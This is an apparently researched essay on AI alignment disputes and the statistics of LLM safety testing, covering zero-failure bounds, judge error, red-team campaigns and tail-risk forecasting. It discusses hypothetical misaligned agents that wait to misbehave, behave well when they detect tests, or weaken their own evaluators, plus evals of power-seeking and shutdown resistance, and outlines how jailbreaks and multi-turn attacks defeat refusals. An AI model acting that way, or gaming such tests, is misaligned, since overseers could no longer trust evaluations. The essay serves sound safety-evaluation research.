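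Turner's argument is weakest on agents that become more capable. Turner imagines Nate Soares of MIRI objecting that a smarter agent considers more options, which brings the curse back. Turner replies that an agent which cares about diamonds would avoid becoming "smart" in a way that made it deceive itself. The imaginary Soares answers that the AI would then have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts that it would face a version of the problem but thinks it would have advantages that people lack. This relies on the agent using its current judgment to predict which improvements would damage that judgment.

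Another objection, from a commenter on Turner's essay, is that sufficiently reflective agents work out what their habits are for, turn that into an explicit goal and pursue it everywhere instead of continuing to follow the habits. A kind person with rules such as "don't kill" and "cheer people up" might combine them into a single theory of the greater good and then do terrible things in its name. A second commenter replied that few people who grow up with such values abandon them, even among philosophers, because their existing values lead them to resist the change. Evidence about people is of limited use here, since no human has rebuilt their own mind the way an advanced AI system might.

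In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, Quintin Pope argues that the lessons of computer security don't apply to giving an AI system good values. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope considers an alignment technique that produces an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because the training procedure doesn't change in order to defeat the technique. That procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its score.

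Pope's 99% is the share of attempts that produce an AI system with human-compatible values, whereas a violation rate is the share of prompts that a finished system answers unsafely. A violation rate doesn't establish whether a system has good values, because a system with bad values could still refuse 99% of harmful requests, and attackers could fool a system with good ones. Under Pope's figure, the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts. If developers independently train 50 powerful models with this technique, the chance that at least one lacks human-compatible values is 39%.

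Pope adds that good values cannot require perfect robustness, because even very moral people would act badly under enough pain, hunger or exhaustion. He cares about whether a person or an AI system steers towards or away from inputs that would corrupt its values. People try to avoid being tortured, and he observes that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. He also asked ChatGPT about its vulnerability and took its answers as a sign that it already had a weak preference against being manipulated.

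The observation about ordinary conversations is better evidence than the answers, because a misaligned model could have learned to give the same answers. But it mostly concerns short exchanges in which a chatbot had little to gain from breaking its rules, so it doesn't settle what an agent would do over weeks of work in which breaking a rule would help it finish. Pope's test is still useful for agents. A developer could give an agent harmless opportunities to weaken its own evaluator and count how often it took them. The count would be better evidence about selection inside the agent than the same number of failures on unrelated prompts, although a model that recognized the test could still behave well until the test ended.

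### When to assume the worst

Shlegeris tries to distinguish when worst-case reasoning is appropriate from when it isn't. He expects that if a developer has built a misaligned AI system and ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden dangers, the system will find something they miss. It isn't reassuring that only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be devastating, because the system is looking for those actions. Blocking only some of its options achieves little.

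Shlegeris argues that training is different because stochastic gradient descent isn't designed to produce a dangerous model. If half of the models it might produce are safe, the developer has a 50% chance of getting a safe one. A dangerous model that could go undetected in training is a threat only to the extent that training is likely to produce it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris says he had confused the two situations until the day before he wrote the essay.

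In Hilton's example, then, developers need to know how often a training method produces a model that waits for 2032, because the mere possibility of one is not enough to condemn the method. But once they have such a model, its good average behavior does not protect them, since the model determines when it fails. Shlegeris also reports that some researchers think dangerous models are common among those that training could produce. Their argument is about frequency, and it can be wrong even if a misaligned model would be very hard to contain once built.

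People sometimes assume the worst for reasons that have little to do with what they expect to happen. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, because a method that is secure in that case is also secure in easier ones. Researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely may also focus on bad scenarios because their work could make the most difference there. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with separating whether things will go badly from which possibilities deserve attention. A project that assumes a model is misaligned is therefore not evidence that models usually are.

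### What jailbreaks say about a model's values

Attacks on existing models might show how well training instills values. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break a rule it was trained to follow. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the LessWrong forum, takes the fact that jailbreaks still work as a sign that models haven't absorbed these rules at all. Inner misalignment means that a model has learned to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, even though its training rewarded the right behavior.

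The post uses refusals as a test case because they ought to be easy to train. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule, the training data contain many examples of it, and companies have strong reasons to enforce it. Models also seem able to recognize that the requests are harmful, since they can still identify them as harmful after a jailbreak. Yet superficial changes to a request repeatedly defeat the training. The post concludes that the models learned narrow cues that lead to refusals on familiar requests, and that optimists are wrong to expect good values to emerge almost automatically.

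Several readers replied that a model can be deceived without having bad values. Some jailbreaks work by telling the model a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do, and a person who believed the story might help too. One reader suggested that such a model is gullible rather than immoral. This explanation doesn't cover jailbreaks that are mostly gibberish and give the model nothing false to believe. The same reader pointed out that a language model can imitate many characters, so a jailbreak may replace the helpful assistant with another character instead of changing the assistant's values. The post's author answered that people need the whole model to be safe, including whichever character it imitates.

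Jailbreaks show that a rule can hold on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones, which undermines any inference from average behavior to behavior in a new job, but they don't show that a model looks for unusual inputs itself. Pope can accept the evidence from every successful jailbreak and still argue that an agent acting on its own would avoid such inputs. Jailbreaks are therefore stronger evidence about the danger of new tools and powers than about the danger of an agent waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

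### The points in dispute

Yudkowsky and his critics agree on more than their argument about security suggests. The MIRI dialogue advises against building any AI system that runs a search which would hurt people if it found something. Arbital adds that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. *Useful does not mean secure*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's approach, says the approach's first line of defense is to build a system that is "nice," without relying on being able to defeat it. Pope says he wants the same thing, and that Yudkowsky just thinks it is much harder. Pope also accepts that a bad enough alignment failure would create an intelligent adversary.

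A rough formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let m be the probability that training produces a misaligned agent, and s the probability that such an agent finds an opportunity and causes a catastrophe. A well-meaning agent can cause one by accident, with probability q per action over n actions. If nq is small, then

probability of catastrophe ≈ m · s + (1 − m) · n · q.

Suppose m is 5%, s is 50%, and the agent takes a million actions with an accident rate of one in 100 million. The misaligned case contributes 2.5 percentage points and accidents contribute 0.95, for a total of about 3.5%. Cutting the accident rate by 90% lowers the total only to 2.6%. If m is 0.1% instead, the same cut lowers the total from about 1.05% to 0.15%. The average failure rate of a well-meaning agent therefore matters much more to someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely than to someone who thinks it is common.

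Pope and Yudkowsky differ most over m. In 2023 Pope put the chance of doom from AI at around 5% and said Yudkowsky considered it nearly certain. Pope and Turner expect training on human behavior and human feedback to produce values close enough to human ones, much as upbringing does. Yudkowsky thinks a system that looks aligned on familiar inputs may have learned something else. The jailbreak post supports his view to the extent that refusals are a fair example of what training can teach.

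They also disagree about whether q stays low when a well-meaning agent becomes much more capable. Turner thinks it does, because the agent uses its intelligence to avoid plans that would corrupt its judgment. Arbital warns that superhuman optimization could expose flaws that people failed to foresee, even if nobody wanted the result. Today's chatbots offer little direct evidence, because hardly any have had the chance to redesign how they judge their own plans.

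Shlegeris's distinction allows for parts of both positions. For choosing a training method, a developer can use m, the share of training runs that would produce a misaligned agent. When the developer is deciding whether to give a particular agent dangerous powers and can't rule out that it is misaligned, s is more urgent. This is the chance that a misaligned agent could get past every safeguard. Neither number is a violation rate or can be measured with a test set of ordinary prompts. To estimate s, testers can have a capable model try as hard as it can to defeat the safeguards and see how often it succeeds. They have no comparable way to estimate m, because an agent with good values and one that is waiting for a better opportunity may give the same answers until then.

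## What a test with no failures shows

Safety tests often find no violations. Such a result makes a high violation rate unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The lowest rate it can rule out depends mainly on the number of prompts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has a violation rate of p, and testers give it n prompts drawn independently from the input distribution. The chance that they see no violations is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, set

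(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The equation then becomes np ≈ 3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a model gets through n trials with no failures, statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on its violation rate, because a model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This is known as the rule of three. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. That probability would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand.

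James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ranged from 4 to 120 such injuries per 1,000 operations, and the high bounds came from small series.

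AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the exact 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true violation rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test. Testers would need about 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

The bound is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, a substance doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one has reacted. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's known risk. A doctor who took 1.8% as the actual risk would stay with the old agent, though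 nothing suggests the new one is worse.

Winkler and his co-authors instead begin with a prior, which is what they believed before seeing the data. They assume that the new agent is about as risky as the old one on average, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they estimate the risk at 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. The developer of a language model could likewise start from the previous model's violation rate. That seems reasonable for common violations if the two models had similar training, but there is much less basis for it with rare violations that nobody measured in the previous model either.

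Treating the bound as an estimate can also understate a risk. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while the statisticians' own estimate was 5.3%. A developer who used an upper bound as the old model's violation rate would similarly overstate the new model's improvement.

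### How many prompts a claim needs

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts a test with no failures must include to support several claims. Red-teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker. Kaur works for a security company, APIsec, which may have a commercial interest in how developers test their models. But the code is public, and the formulas are simple enough that anyone can check the figures with a calculator.

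Most of the calculations compare two possible violation rates, p and half of p, because safety reports often claim to have halved a rate. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n.

| What a clean test should achieve | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of the lower rate | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
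| Keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiply the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiply the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If violation rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely before a test, 520 prompts with no failures lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%, which is strong evidence from a test of modest size. For rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the same test lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 49.9%. This second result hardly depends on Kaur's choice to compare a rate with its half. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts would multiply the odds against a rate of one in 100,000 by only 1.005.

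The shift a developer should ask for depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer who starts out undecided needs the shift in the last row of the table. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of one in 100 and about 92,000 at one in 10,000.

Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a clean test can't double the odds if the violation rate is below about one in 72,000. A rich developer might exceed the limit, though writing that many distinct prompts is harder than running them. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, since nobody has good estimates. If it is, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than asking for larger benchmarks. Another option is to extrapolate from the violations that do occur.

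Kaur finds that at a 1% rate, a clean test of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a test with exactly one violation. Both outcomes favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five violations in such a test and one with a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. At a rate of one in 100,000, a single violation nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result changes almost nothing. A violation that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can fail.

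Kaur then compares these requirements with the sizes of eight test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed for a rate of one in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts per model. With the existing suites, the chance is between 15% and 59%.

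Kaur audits the suites' sizes rather than their quality, taking only the number of prompts from each suite and assuming the violation rates. The smallest suite, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that check whether a model refuses too much, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Neither was meant to find harmful answers the way AdvBench does.

### Repeated prompts and repeated answers

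The rule of three assumes that prompts are independent, but many test prompts are near-copies of each other. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that commonly used sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items, and that researchers sometimes test on as few as 40. AdvBench and XSTest consist mainly of short English prompts with a very repetitive structure. A model that refuses one of these prompts will probably refuse its near-copies too, so the copies add little information.

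Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of near-copies, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size would be 520/1.9, or about 274, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With ρ = 1, the effective sample size would be 52 and the upper bound would be 5.6%.

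Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size in the rule of three gives only an approximation. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They would have to estimate it from another model that fails on some of the prompts, and hope that the new model's failures cluster in a similar way.

Several answers to the same prompt are also related, which matters when a developer reports a rate without making clear what it counts. In *Claude 2*, its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it had tested the model on a large, representative set of harmful prompts. According to Kaur, the accompanying model card reports that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

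But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card gives no count of harmful answers. If one harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been from four to 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The rate per answer predicts how many violations users will receive if each asks once. The rate per prompt is closer to a persistent user's chance of getting a harmful answer in five tries.

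Anthropic also said that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. If this means half as many harmful cases on the same 328 prompts, Claude 1.3 would have had about eight to Claude 2's four. Two equally safe models would split 12 cases at least that unevenly nearly 40% of the time.

### Judges that miss violations

If a judge detects only a fraction s of the violations, a test with no recorded failures limits s × p rather than the violation rate p, and the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(ns), where n is the number of prompts. A judge that misses half of the violations doubles the bound. If the judge never detects a certain kind of violation, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs, however many prompts the testers use.

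Beyer and colleagues criticize evaluations in which nobody checks the judge's decisions by hand, and warn that judges can be biased towards particular models or attacks. Most judges are programs trained and tested mainly on English, so a test in another language may show no violations partly because the judge missed them. Testers can estimate s by having people label a sample of answers, but the sample has to include violations. If a model almost never produces them, the testers will need violations from other models, which the judge may detect at a different rate.

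Kaur suggests that a stricter judge could make a small test more informative. If the judge also counts borderline answers, violations become more common, so finding none is stronger evidence of safety. This works only if the tester knows how borderline answers relate to fully harmful ones. Otherwise, finding no violations in 3,000 prompts gives the same 0.1% bound for fully harmful answers as for borderline ones. To conclude that fully harmful answers are 100 times rarer, the tester would have to know that they make up about one in 100 of the answers the judge counts.

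### Test prompts and real prompts

Even with a perfect judge and 100,000 independent prompts, a test would measure the violation rate only for prompts like its own. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real messages on a measure of shared vocabulary, and 0.19 and 0.055 on a measure based on meaning. On other measures, the two test sets differed from each other about as much as from the real messages, so a result of no failures on AdvBench may not hold even on HarmBench.

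AdvBench differs from ordinary conversation, as a set of harmful requests should, so the bound from an AdvBench test with no failures doesn't apply to ordinary traffic unless the tester can justify an assumption linking the two. Comparing AdvBench with LMSYS-Chat-1M shows much less about how well it represents attackers, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. AdvBench could be far from everyday chat and still close to what attackers write, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

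### What a failed attack is worth

An expert attacker changes each prompt in response to the model's last answer, so the prompts aren't independent trials and the rule of three doesn't apply to them. An expert who sends 100 prompts has made one attempt, which Kaur calls a campaign. A second independent trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first person learned.

The value of a failed campaign depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that it would succeed against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

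(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, which Kaur chose for illustration, one failed campaign multiplies the odds by nine. A test with prompts fixed in advance would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds between violation rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 by the same factor. However, the campaign measures what a skilled attacker can find rather than the violation rate.

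A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a failure informative. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the two are equal, it leaves the odds unchanged. This can happen because the attackers are too weak to break any model, or because they can break nearly all of them and failed this time by chance. Anthropic makes a similar point to FAR.AI's in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a page on programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, where it says it knows of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. If every model can eventually be broken, testers have to define a safe one by what it withstands within a stated budget.

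To measure q₁, testers can run the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often have such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them. The automated attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried in 2023 failed a similar check. Small software mistakes can also weaken an attack without its designers realizing it. In an experiment by Beyer and colleagues, mishandling spaces in the text cut an automated attack's success rate by 28%. A developer who saw only the weaker result might have thought the model was more resistant than it was.

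Skilled attackers may also find no failures because they try the wrong kind of attack. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) describes how expert testers used conversations of several messages to get harmful answers from models whose defenses researchers had mostly tested against automated, single-message attacks. The failure of those automated attacks had been weak evidence about what a person could do in an ordinary chat window.

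Anthropic paid people according to their success in getting a model protected by its classifiers to answer ten harmful questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody reported a method that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, though some harmful information did get out. Because the testers were paid to succeed and tried for so long, their failure is more informative than a benchmark of a few hundred prompts. But the 3,000 hours can't be counted as 3,000 trials, and an attacker who needed only one answer could have succeeded where these testers failed. The system they attacked also refused many more requests than later versions. Anthropic reports that an updated version was similarly robust, but it tested that version on synthetic evaluations, which have their own q₁.

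A test with no failures shows less if the model can recognize that it is being tested, and more skilled attackers can't fix this. Testers may break a known unsafe model 90% of the time, but their q₁ for the model under test is lower if that model behaves better when it suspects a test. If an agent waits to misbehave until it is sure nobody is checking, q₁ could be close to zero, and a hundred failed campaigns would barely change the odds that it is unsafe.

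## Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A test of n prompts with no failures can't rule out violation rates below about 3/n, so a developer checking for one-in-a-million failures would seem to need millions of prompts. Researchers have proposed three ways to use fewer. A group led by researchers at Anthropic extrapolates from the test prompts that came closest to failing. Academics at New York University and Columbia University sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. Researchers at a nonprofit hope to calculate the probability of a failure from the model's internal workings, without producing the failure.

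### Extending a line beyond the test

Two prompts that both get refusals in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a trillion. A count of failures ignores this difference, and Jones and colleagues make use of it. They measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a test set, including prompts that the model refused, and convert each one into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p),

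using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, but it can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1. A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 1,000 gives −1.93, and 50% gives 0.37.

The researchers keep only the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, they treat the highest score as the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest as the level that one in 100 reaches. They plot each score against the logarithm of n, where one prompt in n reaches that score, then fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to larger n. Converting a score on the line back into a probability gives a forecast of Q(n), the level that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds.

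The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve for most distributions. A similar theorem covers maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends, after rescaling, towards one of only three families of curves. If the scores belong to the family that statisticians call Gumbel, the share of prompts that score above a high level s shrinks exponentially as s rises:

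P(ψ > s) ≈ e^(−(s − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants. Setting this share equal to 1/n and solving for s gives

s = μ + β log n,

which is a straight line in log n.

As an invented example, suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test prompts is one in 1,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the other eight lie on the line between them. The score then rises by 0.69 each time n grows tenfold. Because of the double logarithm, each rise halves the exponent of the probability, which goes from 10^−6 to 10^−3 and then to 10^−1.5.

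| Prompts (n) | Score | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.24 | 3.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.55 | 18% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 42% | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no violations. But the line forecasts that the worst prompt in a million would produce a violation on 42% of tries.

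The theory also allows for two other families of curves, in which the tail would not be straight, and the researchers chose Gumbel by analogy. During training, a model's prediction error falls along a similar line as developers add computing power, and drawing more prompts to find a higher maximum resembles training in that both are searches. Nor does the theory determine how large n has to be before the straight part begins. If the ten highest scores in a small test still belong to the bulk of prompts, the line will have the wrong slope.

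A line fitted to only ten points is also sensitive to chance. Suppose the highest elicitation probability in the example had happened to be one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. A line drawn through just the highest and tenth-highest prompts would then forecast 22% for 10,000 prompts instead of 3.2%. If the highest had been one in 10,000, the forecast would be 0.2%. Fitting all ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

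Extending a smooth line also can't predict a sudden jump in the chance of failure. Model B, one of the two invented models compared at the start, fails only on a phrase that appears in one prompt in a million. A thousand prompts without the phrase contain no sign of this failure, so a line fitted to their scores and extended to one in a million would miss it. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next.

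### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts asking for harmful information. The researchers discarded prompts that contained the key word of the answer, then calculated how likely four models from 2024 were to respond with one specific harmful sentence: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

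The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and used them to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for real use. They then compared the forecast with the actual value. They ran the same comparison for a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and estimates the extremes from it.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
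|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Forecasts of that probability that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error in the share of prompts above a set threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Typical error in the chance of at least one violation | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

Fitting a bell curve is close to inferring rare failures from average behavior, since every test prompt influences the fit equally. It did much worse, and mostly erred by underestimating the risk. In this experiment, average behavior predicted rare failures poorly even though the input distribution stayed the same.

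In their introduction, the researchers report that when they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. A typical error of a factor of 50 seems hard to reconcile with that unless the other 28% were very far off. If both figures describe the same forecasts, those 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average, even if all the closer ones were off by a full factor of ten. The method gives no margin of error, so a developer couldn't tell whether a given forecast was close or far off. Larger tests reduced the typical error, which for sets of 10,000 prompts fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test prompts to about 19 with 1,000.

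In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the key word, however they were worded. Sometimes no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a prompt in the larger set did. The line forecast this correctly 75% of the time, with an average error of 16 percentage points. A developer who assumed that the highest value in the test would hold in use would have been wrong by 57 points.

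To study misaligned behavior, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 107 two-option questions, and in each, one option involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers wanted to forecast whether any of tens of thousands of ordinary system prompts would lead the model to pick that option.

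The line's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The line's advantage was smaller on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the bad option above 50%, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the bell curve. Those are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

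These results are weak evidence about how agents behave. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work. A model that planned to behave safely until 2032 could pick the safe option under every system prompt, so there would be no rising trend to extrapolate.

All of these forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the misuse forecasts also assume that attackers don't adapt. None extends further than about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would require a millionfold extension. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, since each tenfold increase is one more equal step along it. But when they used forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the overestimate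 grew the further they extrapolated. The forecasts correctly identified the better model 63% of the time overall and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference. They may therefore be more useful for deciding where to test next than for certifying a failure rate over a billion queries.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Fitting the line requires accurate elicitation probabilities. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single prompt, so most of the misuse forecasts relied on one fixed sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure the probability of any harmful answer with far fewer samples.

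They use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. Instead of waiting for the model to produce a harmful answer, they sample from a version of it that produces harmful answers often, then correct for the difference. If y₁ to yₖ are k answers from the unsafe version, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · T(yᵢ)/U(yᵢ).

Here h(y) is 1 if the judge labels answer y harmful and 0 otherwise. T(y) is the probability that the target model gives exactly that answer, and U(y) is the same probability for the unsafe version. Anyone with access to both models can calculate T(y) and U(y) by multiplying each model's probabilities for the tokens in y.

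Suppose the target gives one particular harmful answer with probability one in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it will appear about 250 times, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct value of one in 10,000. The answer has a 95% chance of never appearing in 500 samples from the target itself.

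The unsafe version has to resemble the target. If the unsafe version almost never gives some harmful answer that the target does give, most estimates will be too low, and the occasional sample that includes the answer will have an enormous weight. The researchers make the unsafe version by shifting the target's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To keep the two models similar, they blend in the target's own token probabilities and can let the target finish an answer that the unsafe version began. They choose the combination that should give the least noisy estimates.

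On 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear, two faults that can occur without a harmful request. It reduced the number of samples most for the rarest faults. However, the researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too small for this comparison to verify.

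The researchers first had each model answer every request once, always choosing the most probable token. They then drew the brute-force samples, 10,000 answers to each request, with ordinary randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
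| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

None of the requests included a jailbreak. Most of them have some chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but a tester who tried each request once would conclude that the model refuses almost everything. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled a few times, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each.

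With so many samples, even rare errors by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave any. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model's refusals, because it flagged at least one answer from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of requests. But part of the increase for the other models could come from judging errors, and the researchers acknowledge that automated judges are fallible. They tested only small open-weight models that answer without reasoning first, and only in single-message conversations.

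### What rewording does to an estimate

An elicitation probability, even an accurate one, applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rephrasings resembled the ways different people might ask for the same thing and weren't attempts to trick the model being tested, but the probability of a harmful answer still often changed by several orders of magnitude.

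One request about spreading hostility to foreigners had a probability of about one in eight million with Llama-3.1-8B. In the worst of its 25 rewordings, the probability was 28%. With Phi-4, the probability for the same request rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high. The researchers therefore drew fresh answers to the worst rewordings by ordinary sampling, and the results agreed with the estimates. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

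A benchmark that contains one wording of each request therefore reveals little about the request itself. Removing the randomness from a model's answers doesn't solve this, since a user can still ask in other words. The finding also helps explain how a model can have a low average violation rate and a bad tail without any strange inputs, because some ordinary phrasings are much worse than others.

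The researchers accordingly forecast over many prompts rather than one. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

This is the formula for repeated tries, with new prompts in place of repeated ones. The researchers calculated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and closely predicted the results for the other 70%. This prediction was fairly easy, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any level that no test prompt exceeded. To forecast beyond the worst test prompt, a developer would still need something like a fitted line, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as starting points for it.

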